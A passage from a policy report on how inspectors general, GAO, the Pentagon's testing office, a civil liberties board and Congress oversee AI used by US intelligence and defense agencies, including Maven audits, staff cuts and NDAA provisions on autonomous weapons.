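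The other IGs' audits are harder to trace. Even the title of an audit of the CIA's AI, for example, might be classified, so the lack of a public listing would be weak evidence that the CIA's IG had ignored the law.

### The joint evaluation at the NSA

Inspectors general had already reviewed the NSA's AI once. In August 2020 the Pentagon's IG announced an evaluation of how the NSA was bringing AI into signals intelligence. It later ended that project to start again jointly with the NSA's IG, and the two offices announced the new evaluation in August 2021. The new evaluation was meant to assess this use of AI "in accordance with DoD and Intelligence Community guidance". The inspectors would therefore compare the NSA with the defense and intelligence communities' own policies, as GAO has to do when it examines exempt AI.

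The inspectors general finished their review on 17 October 2022, 26 months after the first announcement. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2022 to March 2023 summarizes it. The inspectors general found that the NSA had taken steps to bring AI into its operations, but needed to improve its agency-wide inventory of AI and how it wrote, applied and communicated its requirements for documenting AI tools. They also found that the reports the Pentagon's AI center of the time was sending to Congress could be improved. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Pentagon.

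The finding on documentation is more important than its bland wording suggests. Poor understanding of the alert list led the NSA to misdescribe it to the surveillance court. Good records of what an AI tool does, what data it uses and which restrictions apply would help an outside lawyer notice such an error. It is unclear from the public summary whether the missing requirements affected a few experimental tools or ones that analysts used on Americans' messages.

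In a March 2024 records request, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) complained that the Pentagon and the NSA had not released the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even in declassified form. The evaluation's page still marks it as classified but links to a copy in the office's Freedom of Information Act reading room, so the office seems to have released some version, presumably with deletions.

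### The semiannual reports

Every inspector general must report to Congress twice a year, and these reports are often the only regular public account of an intelligence agency's oversight. In its report for April to September 2025, the NSA Office of the Inspector General listed three audits, four evaluations and seven inspections. None is named as a review of AI, but some descriptions are too vague to rule it out, such as that of an evaluation of the NSA's "compliance with certain processes and practices". On 29 May 2026 the office released an unclassified version of its *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026).

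The intelligence community (IC) inspector general completed five projects between October 2025 and March 2026 and had twelve others under way. It described none of them as a review of AI, and described one only as an inspection of "a sensitive IC program". Of the 30 recommendations it made in those six months, 12 appear only in the classified version of its report, including seven of the nine from an inspection of the office that keeps the Director's staff working in an emergency.

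The most informative of the three on AI is the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The Pentagon's IG keeps the recommendation from the joint Maven evaluation secret, but the NGA's IG published a summary. According to the summary, the NGA had made "significant progress" in building Maven into its work and supplying it to the military, in line with Pentagon policy, but had no formal process for prioritizing, standardizing and maintaining Maven's current and future AI capabilities.

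The inspector general recommended documenting such a process, with milestones, a plan for maintaining Maven and a way of handling requests for new features. A documented process could help commanders who are waiting for a fix. But the summary does not cover how often Maven mistakes one kind of object for another, which was outside the evaluation's objective.

The NGA's IG also listed AI and innovation among the agency's main management challenges. It had 14 projects under way at the end of March 2026, and the objectives of three are classified. One of the three is titled *Management Alert for NGA's Support to the Targeting Enterprise*, and the office expected to finish it in May 2026. It may concern Maven, the maps and images that the military uses for targeting, or something else.

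### Reviews without publication, and gaps in the reviews

The main reviews of intelligence AI have become public to very different degrees.

| Review | Finished | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the FBI and the DEA's intelligence office | December 2024 | The whole report |
| AI at the NSA, under the same law | Between October 2024 and March 2025 | The questions and a one-sentence result |
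| AI at the Director of National Intelligence's office | Not stated | A mention that the work influenced legislation |
| AI in the NSA's signals intelligence | October 2022 | A summary, and apparently a released copy |
| Maven at the NGA | February 2026 | A summary, including the recommendation |
| Language technology at the Pentagon's intelligence agencies | August 2023 | Little beyond the title and date |

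The IGs have examined the NSA's AI at least twice, but their findings are not public. For example, a reader can learn that the FBI risks buying products in which suppliers have hidden AI, why its staff cannot easily detect it, and what they have tried. Intelligence agencies buy commercial software too, so the NSA may well have the same problem. The public sentence about its audit does not mention suppliers, so a reader cannot tell whether the auditors found no problem, found one and classified it, or never asked.

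Outsiders can learn more from reviews of civilian agencies. Two public reviews from 2026 cover the Agriculture Department's AI controls and the use of generative AI in veterans' health care. The subject of the second review alone identifies the technology examined and where in the department staff use it. Outsiders cannot learn even that much about the NGA's three classified projects. The civilian findings are also more specific. The Small Business Administration's IG reported that its agency needed an AI governance board. The NSA's IG reported that governance could be stronger, which could mean that the agency had no such board or that it had minor paperwork delays.

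A full report also shows what the reviewers left out. The Justice Department's auditors wrote that they had not comprehensively reviewed the Ethics Council's process and had not checked whether the FBI and the DEA complied with NSM-25. They described no tests of AI tools. Outsiders know about these gaps only because the IG published the report. The NSA audit could have the same gaps or could have gone much deeper, but outsiders can't tell because its length, methods and limits are secret.

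The NSA audit is harder to publish than the DEA audit. The DEA's office had one AI tool, which worked on openly available reporting, while details of the NSA's tools may reveal whose messages it can read. That risk justifies withholding the tools' names, targets and error rates. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the kind of finding that the Justice Department's IG published, such as an unfinished inventory or a queue for approval, which reveals almost nothing about what an agency can do. The NGA's public summary identifies a missing process in a targeting system.

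The NSA Office of the Inspector General publishes blunter judgments about information security than about AI. An outside accounting firm evaluates the agency's information security program each year, and OMB counts a program as effective if it scores at least four out of five. In its report for April to September 2025, the office disclosed 13 findings and said the program did not meet OMB's definition of effective as of 31 May 2025. It could report this failure without describing the weaknesses because OMB had set a standard that applies to both secret and ordinary agencies. Until someone sets a similar standard for AI, an IG who wants to say publicly that an intelligence agency's AI controls are inadequate has to either use vague language or include classified details.

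## Do the watchdogs have the access, staff and independence they need?

A common standard for AI would give inspectors general (IGs) something to measure against, but they would still need access to the systems, staff who understand them and the freedom to report bad news without losing their jobs. Long-standing laws let agency heads stop some of an IG's work and keep GAO away from much of what the intelligence agencies do. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has also shrunk the Pentagon's testing office, dismissed the Pentagon's IG and left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board with too few members to act.

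### When an agency head can stop an inspector general

Section 408 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets the defense secretary forbid the Pentagon's IG to start, continue or finish an audit, investigation or subpoena if the secretary decides that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The power covers work that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, criminal investigations by other parts of the department that concern national security, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. If the secretary uses this power, the IG must notify the armed services and government oversight committees of both chambers within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

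The CIA director can stop any audit, inspection or investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect "vital national security interests". The director must give the House and Senate intelligence committees the reasons within seven days and tell the inspector general, who may send the committees comments. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general.

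Congress hears about a CIA veto sooner, but the Pentagon's procedure is harder to evade. The Pentagon's inspector general reports a veto to Congress, so a secretary could not hide one by failing to report it, whereas at the CIA the first report comes from the official who imposed the veto.

These powers cover most of the AI that matters here. An audit of Maven's accuracy would need operational plans or intelligence, unlike an audit of an unclassified payroll assistant. Yet there seems to be no public record of a defense secretary or CIA director formally using these powers. The Pentagon and NGA IGs, for example, completed their evaluation of Maven.

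The best-known use of a similar power was in 1998, when Attorney General Janet Reno delayed a report by the Justice Department's inspector general (IG) on allegations that linked the CIA and Nicaragua's Contra rebels to crack cocaine dealing. She cited a law enforcement concern, and the IG published the report some months later.

A CIA veto could stay secret, because the director's statement to Congress may be classified. An IG who expects a veto might also choose a safer subject, which would leave no record. Agency heads can also apply pressure in other ways, as when the CIA investigated its own IG's office in 2007. The veto could limit audits of AI, but no public evidence shows that it has.

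### What GAO can see of intelligence work

GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records. But under section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, it cannot sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It therefore depends largely on the intelligence agencies' cooperation.

For years the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had too little access to the intelligence agencies, according to Gene Dodaro, who headed GAO until 2025. In testimony to a House subcommittee, McClanahan, a lawyer and critic of the agencies' secrecy, quoted Dodaro's complaint that their resistance "has greatly impeded GAO's work for the intelligence committees". Dodaro thought the resistance also endangered GAO's work for other committees, including Armed Services.

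In 2010 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO's access, in consultation with the comptroller general, who heads GAO. The requirement is still in the version of the law that FindLaw published in 2024. McClanahan describes the requirement as a middle course, because Congress agreed that someone had to clarify the rules but left the job to the executive branch.

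In 2011, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information*. Under the directive, agencies are to cooperate with the Government Accountability Office "to the fullest extent possible", but how much they share depends on the kind of information.

| Kind of information | What GAO can expect |
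|---|---|
| Finished intelligence reports that bear on a GAO review, and information on running government-wide programs | Agencies generally provide it |
| Information for reviews that do not concern core intelligence work | Agencies decide case by case |
| Information for reviews of core intelligence work, where the intelligence committees have oversight | Agencies generally withhold it |
| Intelligence sources and methods, and covert action | Agencies do not provide it |

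Core work includes collection operations, counterintelligence, intelligence funding, and "intelligence analyses and analytical techniques". The directive also gives GAO no authority to audit certain confidential spending, including money the CIA can account for on its director's word alone.

An agency may not issue a blanket refusal to GAO, or refuse a request just because the national intelligence budget pays for the program. It must look for another way to meet a request before denying it. If it refuses, it must send GAO a written justification, with a copy to ODNI. Unlike the law on IG vetoes, the directive does not require anyone to notify Congress of a refusal, so GAO has to complain to the committees itself. The head of each agency is responsible for its decisions on access, and GAO has no right of appeal to an outsider.

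Suppose the NSA used AI to rank intercepted messages by importance. GAO could probably ask how the agency recruits AI specialists or manages its suppliers, and it might receive a finished intelligence report that relied on the tool. But the ranking method looks like an analytical technique, so GAO would generally not be able to check how the tool worked or learn how often it ranked an important message too low.

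Pentagon agencies such as the NSA and the NGA belong to both the defense department and the intelligence community. The department's own rules on GAO access take precedence for these agencies, except for national intelligence information about programs funded at least partly by the national intelligence budget. GAO's access to a targeting tool could therefore depend on which budget pays for it. GAO has had some success with these agencies. NGA officials talked to GAO about Maven's contracts, and two intelligence agencies took part in its survey of ten military uses of AI. Both reviews dealt with management and safeguards, which the directive makes easiest to study.

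The directive did help. Aftergood (2011), in *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*, expected it to expand GAO's role, and FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) later described that role as revived. FAS's example was a 2014 Senate hearing on how many contractors the agencies employed and why. This was useful oversight, but it concerned the agencies' workforce rather than their intelligence operations.

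Access also does not guarantee publication. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of US military policy, reports in *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter in July 2026. The Pentagon said the report contained "Controlled Unclassified Information", a label for material that is sensitive but not classified. GAO had evidently been able to do the audit, so the decision limited what the public could learn more than what the auditors could. The Pentagon could apply the same label to a GAO report on military AI.

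### The cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has lost far more than the other watchdogs. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. He set a target staff of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

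The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the effects, and GAO published *Weapon Systems Testing* on 30 June 2026. GAO compared staffing data from before and after the order and interviewed officials, including the "action officers" who assess individual weapons programs.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
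| Weapons programs under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Deputy directors | Senior executives | Action officers doubling as deputies |
| Outside analysts | Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization | Contract support ended, with test data out of reach for about two months |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 positions were filled, so the 126 figure somewhat exaggerates the loss of people. Even so, there were about two programs for every authorized civilian position before the order and nearly four by January 2026. These figures exclude military staff and contractors.

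The cuts fell unevenly across the office. GAO found that the land warfare team went from 19 positions before the order to 5 in January 2026, while the cyber assessment team went from 10 to 9. Hegseth's reorganization also closed a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Judging by its name, that directorate was the part of the office most involved with AI.

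The former deputy directors belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the career civil service, and had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the military services. Action officers now do the deputies' work on top of their own, at a lower rank and without supervisory positions. Rank matters because testers often have to tell a general that an expensive weapon does not work. The director told GAO he was trying to turn the action officers' jobs into senior supervisory ones.

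Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. When Senator Mark Kelly asked whether he had cut the office because it planned to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile defense system, Hegseth said the problem was years of delays, not that program, Defense Daily reported. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But in August 2026 two Democrats on the armed services committees, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, were still asking Hegseth for any study behind the cuts or the savings. According to their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), the Pentagon had acknowledged in an earlier reply that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, was involved in the internal review.

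GAO's evidence that oversight has suffered is fairly strong. Action officers said they had to cover more programs, or programs in fields they did not know, and they identified a gap in electronic warfare. They lost access to test data while taking over former colleagues' work. They also had less secure office space, which made classified programs harder to oversee, and many of the exempt AI systems are classified.

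The consequences for troops are less certain. The action officers told GAO that the cuts raised the risk of weapons arriving with undocumented flaws, but GAO did not confirm a case in which this had happened. The cuts also do not explain the whole fall in the number of programs under oversight. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The office wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing and providing independent evaluations, but it could have done so while examining fewer weapons in less detail.

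### Fast-track weapons

The Pentagon buys many new weapons through the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips some of the usual steps so that troops get equipment sooner. Programs on this route fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate, although the office can choose to oversee them. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of them. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs.

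Action officers worry that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational tests and the live-fire tests that show how well a weapon and its crew survive an attack. GAO reported this as a concern, not as something the services had done. The gap in the mandate predates Hegseth's order, but a smaller office has less capacity to fill it voluntarily.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires realistic tests of a fast-track weapon, but if DOT&E doesn't oversee them, the service that wants the weapon judges the results. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee fast-track and classified programs, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing. It also raised the possibility of a Pentagon-run repository for test data and of more secure workspace.

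### Congress and the testing budget

Congress objected to the cuts but has not reversed them. In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on about $336 million for testing in fiscal 2026, some $18 million more than the White House had requested. They also told Hegseth to explain, within two months of the bill becoming law, how the Pentagon would meet its independent testing requirements, according to Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*. The instruction was not legally binding because it was in a statement accompanying the bill. The explanation had still not arrived in May. A separate defense law for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job.

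The Pentagon then asked to cut funding for operational testing by about two-thirds. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a list of its research and testing accounts, shows $336.1 million for fiscal 2026 and a request of $112.4 million for fiscal 2027. In June the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a subcommittee's draft bill with $127.4 million, which would restore $15 million of the proposed $224 million cut. The subcommittee's chairman, Ken Calvert, had called the original staff cuts "surprising". The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working on its own draft in mid-November.

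The staff cuts came before the proposed budget cut. In fiscal 2026 the testing account was nearly as large as the year before, but the office had about a third of its earlier civilian positions. More money will not necessarily restore oversight unless the office can hire people. The 2027 budget cut is still a proposal, and its effect on oversight would add to what GAO has already found.

### Test reports behind a login

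DOT&E's annual reports used to be one of the few places where the public could read how military technology performed in tests. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed the reports, including 25 years of back issues, from its public website, and readers now need a Pentagon access card. Officials said they removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

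President Reagan's 1984 directive on computer security rested on the same idea, and AI makes it more plausible because software can now sift thousands of pages with little effort. The idea is a weaker reason to withdraw old reports, because foreign governments have had years to copy them. Responsible Statecraft found that many of these reports were still available to anyone with the right link, so withdrawing them mostly inconveniences ordinary readers.

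Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to have an unclassified version. DOT&E must still report to Congress every year, so the public has lost more than Congress has. An analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, told Military Times that Congress would have much less information without the reports, but that seems overstated. It is unclear whether future editions will be made public.

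### The dismissed inspectors general

On 24 January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The emails dismissing them cited "changing priorities". Trump told reporters that such removals were common and that some people thought some of the inspectors general were unfair or not doing their jobs.

A president may remove an IG but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to that IG. Congress tightened the rule after Trump's first term, when he removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's IG, who had alerted Congress to a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. When Trump removed IGs in 2025, he gave neither the notice nor the detailed reasons.

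Storch and seven of the others sued. The administration argued that the Constitution lets the president dismiss such officials. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the removals were unlawful, but she did not order the government to reinstate the IGs because Trump could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. The ruling upheld the notice requirement but left it weak as a deterrent.

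The four posts that matter most for exempt AI have had different histories.

- **Pentagon:** Steven Stebbins ran the office as acting IG after Storch's removal. The Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, Platte Moring, in December 2025.
- **Intelligence community:** Thomas Monheim left in early January 2025, before Trump took office. The Senate confirmed Christopher Fox that October.
- **CIA:** Robin Ashton stepped down around the end of 2024. Trump nominated Peter Thomson, who appears to have taken office since.
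- **NSA:** Storch held this post until he moved to the Pentagon in December 2022, and it then went without a confirmed IG. In May 2026 the NSA Office of the Inspector General published a report whose opening message came from the deputy IG, Kevin Gerrity, which suggests that the post was still vacant.

Only the Pentagon's vacancy resulted from the dismissals, and the NSA's began under President Biden. A deputy can keep audits going but has less standing than a confirmed inspector general in a dispute with the agency's head.

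The dismissals could make IGs more cautious, since they can now see how little the law protects them. The Pentagon office's public work shows no sign of this so far. In December 2025, under Stebbins, it published a report criticizing Hegseth for sending details of a military operation over the messaging app Signal. It finished the Maven evaluation the following February and in June announced the follow-up on its AI recommendations. But audits that nobody proposed would not appear in this record, and most of the work was done before Moring took over or soon after.

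### The oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members. Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left, and the board had not regained a quorum by the end of that year.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were unlawful, reasoning that a board that must criticize the executive branch needs protection from it. The administration argued that Congress wrote no such protection into the board's statute and that the president must be able to control officials who exercise executive power. An appeals court suspended Walton's order that July.

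The statute lacks an explicit protection, so the administration had a serious legal argument. Without a quorum, the board cannot open new reviews or adopt findings, though its staff can continue work that members have already approved. The board had lost its quorum before, including for much of 2017 and 2018, because members left and nobody replaced them, but in 2025 the president caused the loss.

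In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board read the classified record of the government's phone records program and published a judgment on whether the program was lawful and useful. It needed a quorum to do that. Few other bodies could do the same for an AI tool that searches intercepted messages.

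## What stronger forms of oversight have been proposed or tried?

An overseer who can read an agency's secret files, as the oversight board did with the phone records program, may still be unable to judge an AI tool. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem the "double black box". Classification hides national security decisions from most people who might question them, and the AI used in those decisions works in ways that its users, and often its programmers, can't follow. Deeks summarizes the argument in *The Double Black Box* (Just Security) and develops it in a 2025 book. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the book.

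Deeks thinks that even officials acting in good faith become prone to sloppiness and groupthink when they work in secret, because nobody with a different outlook is there to correct them. She expects AI to make it harder to tell whether a secret activity is lawful and effective, to decide who is at fault when it goes wrong, and to get officials to justify it.

Patel cites several examples from the book. A government lawyer who has to approve a tool will struggle to trace the data behind it, especially if a contractor did the training. Members of Congress may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how autonomously it was acting, or whether analysts relied on AI for an important intelligence report. As a result, they may not know which incidents to investigate.

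So far, secrecy and poor records seem to have hindered watchdogs more than the difficulty of understanding how the models work. The FBI could not list its own AI and the Pentagon bought Maven without clear requirements, and neither problem had to do with neural networks. An auditor can measure how often a tool is wrong without knowing how it reaches its answers. Opacity matters more when someone wants to know why a tool gave a particular result, such as flagging one traveler and not another.

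### Deeks's remedies and the objections to them

Deeks's main proposal is a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the law on covert action. Under that law, the president must sign a written finding that a secret operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must keep the intelligence committees informed. Congress wrote the present version in 1991, after the Reagan administration had hidden its arms sales to Iran from the committees. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, an account of a lecture by Deeks, that the president would have to approve high-risk uses of AI. Deeks prefers rules about procedure because legislators can agree on them more easily than on what AI may do.

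Deeks would also have the executive branch notify Congress of certain AI decisions, as the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires for sending troops into hostilities. She would ban AI from nuclear command and control. If Congress can't agree on a whole framework, she suggests it at least require reports on how agencies use AI.

Patel's strongest objection is that these models assume separate, identifiable actions, such as starting a covert operation or deploying troops. A command system that ranks targets may run day and night and produce thousands of suggestions, and no president could sign a finding for each. Congress could instead require notice when an agency first uses a tool for a new purpose or changes it substantially. Congress would then learn that the tool exists and what it is for, but not how each day's suggestions turned out.

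Patel also asks what Congress would do with the information. It might need test results, simulations or case studies to understand a tool, and members and their staff may lack the expertise to judge them. Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with permanent staff, who would build up knowledge that a busy committee can't. This would help with expertise, but Deeks notes that members of both parties see AI as the key to competition with China, so they may still have little interest in supervising it.

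Deeks recommends an interagency process within the executive branch for reviewing high-risk tools, similar to the processes that Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings and reportedly for offensive cyber operations. Reviewers from several departments could have clearances and know the mission, which would address the military's complaint that outsiders know too little. But they would all work for the president, who could abolish the process. President Trump's rescission of NSM-25 is a recent example of how quickly that can happen.

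Allies and technology companies are her less conventional checks. An ally that fights alongside American forces may learn which tools they use, and can make its cooperation depend on limits. But an ally will press hardest about its own troops and citizens, and has little reason to care whether the NSA searches Americans' messages properly. In July 2025, Patel doubted that firms lobbying for military AI would restrain their customer. Within a year, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that one of them would try, and that doing so could hurt the company.

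Deeks says none of these outside checks is perfect or comprehensive. She is even more skeptical of international agreements, because states could hardly verify compliance. Patel is more patient, and points out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entered into force 28 years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Congress already requires the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for declassification, and the public has learned a good deal from the opinions released. Patel would extend the same review to agencies' inventories of high-impact AI, or have the agencies publish summaries. Trump's rescission has since removed the requirement to compile those inventories. She would also have Congress set minimum staffing for agencies' civil liberties offices and require the government to tell the surveillance court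 about the AI it uses. The court's experience with the alert list suggests that someone would also need to check that those descriptions are accurate.

### What Congress enacted for 2026

Congress has not passed a framework statute, but it has put AI provisions into the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy law, which nearly always passes. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) became law in December 2025 and includes that year's intelligence authorization act as a division. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which aim to speed up the use of AI. The table lists the provisions that bear most directly on oversight of the Pentagon.

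| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notify the defense committees of each waiver under the autonomous weapons directive | Within 30 days of the waiver |
| 1507 | Give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber test teams | Before any cut |
| 1513 | Develop physical and cyber security standards for AI contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
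| 1533 | Create a team to write a standard method of assessing AI models | Method by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | Create a senior committee on advanced AI | Report by 31 January 2027 |

Section 1533 comes closest to giving the Pentagon its own equivalent of M-25-21. It requires a team led by the Pentagon's AI office to address performance standards, documentation, testing and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must also set levels of assessment based on the risk of each use and create a process for submitting and approving uses. An auditor could eventually check whether a given tool had gone through that process. GAO has so far had little basis for such checks.

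The weak point is the definition of a "major" system, the only kind the Pentagon must assess by 2028. It covers systems with at least 500 users in the department each year and leaves out those still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful tools may have only a few users. The definition would easily cover a chatbot for drafting emails but not software that forty analysts use to choose targets. OMB's ordinary rules are based on how an AI decision affects people, which is a much better guide to which tools need checking.

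Congress also set no minimum performance standard and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. That is defensible, since a standard written into law in 2025 could be obsolete by 2027. The timetable is harder to defend because new models appear several times a year. The law does usefully require the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone, so they can learn before 2028 if the work stalls.

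The senior committee under section 1535 may provide weaker oversight. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and it must write a policy for evaluating and controlling advanced AI, including systems that approach human-level general ability. It has no staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months. It was due to be set up by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it existed. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on it.

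Under section 1061, a notice of a waiver must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must also be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. This helps outsiders, because Congress could publish a notice without first disputing its classification. But the Pentagon does not have to send a second notice if it extends the waiver beyond the estimate, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require one.

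The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a protection for cyber test teams, which Defense Secretary Hegseth can cut only after justifying the decision to Congress. Teams like these took over weapons with default passwords in tests that the Government Accountability Office reported in 2018.

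For contractors' AI, section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Hegseth had already declared in his January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Having taken that position, the department may not weigh the two sides very carefully, so the committees would need to ask for its reasoning.

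Inspectors general have lacked testing standards for AI, and Section 6603 of the intelligence division calls for policies on such standards for common uses in the intelligence agencies. The standards are to evaluate performance, safety, fairness, lawfulness and other qualities. NSPM-11's four properties do not include fairness or lawfulness, and a president can't rescind a statute. If the agencies write the standards in enough detail, an inspector general could report that an agency had failed to meet them without naming the tool, as the NSA's inspector general already does for information security. There is no public sign yet of how detailed they will be.

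### The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its defense bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would write conditions for them into law. Most of the framework comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

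The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, and then lists what a system must have for people to exercise that judgment:

- supervision by a human operator;
- a way to intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe that returns the system to manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

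The records are the most useful to an overseer. After a mistaken attack, an investigator could find out what the system identified the target as and why, without relying on the memory of an officer who approved dozens of suggestions that day. Records also solve part of Deeks's problem. Nobody can write down everything that happens inside a neural network, but a system can store the image it examined, the label it chose and its confidence in that label.

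The bill would turn the directive's senior review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it on their own authority. It would make DOT&E, despite its much smaller staff, responsible for checking that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

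According to Liang, the committee also proposed an outright ban on using AI or autonomous systems to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had proposed the same ban in 2023. The ban does not cover AI that picks targets for nuclear weapons, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit that too.

The Senate text also does not address the existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether a deputy secretary could still skip the senior review. Its protections against surveillance inside the United States are less specific than those in separate bills from several Democrats.

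Some of those bills would have covered tools that the directive misses. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) applies to autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has a category of "high-consequence" uses that includes cyber operations, intelligence support for lethal targeting and surveillance directed at the homeland. Either definition would cover the software in the earlier example, which suggests targets to an Army officer but can't fire. The committee adopted much of Kelly's bill, but Gillibrand's categories would cover such tools more clearly because they name the activity.

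### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 5 June. The bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year of the act becoming law. The Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues, but could decide for itself how to resolve most of them. The firmest requirement is that the new policy include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force.

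The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, an early subcommittee draft, also included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Because proposals in both chambers would have the Pentagon record AI failures, this is one of the more promising ideas for a compromise.

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the same contrast across the two bills. The House mostly favors industry and innovation, while the Senate relies more on reporting requirements and restrictions. Defenders of the House approach can argue that statutory rules are slow to change, and that a bad definition of autonomy could delay a useful defensive weapon for years. To address that objection, Basumallik and colleagues suggest having the rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit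 them. Pentagon officials might then wait for a rule they disliked to expire, but they would have similar freedom under a directive that they write themselves.

*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in the autumn for strong limits in the final act.

### The intelligence bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee's approach to AI in intelligence agencies relied more on labels and advance notice than on rules of conduct. Its bill, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), went to the full Senate in May. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains what each section would do.

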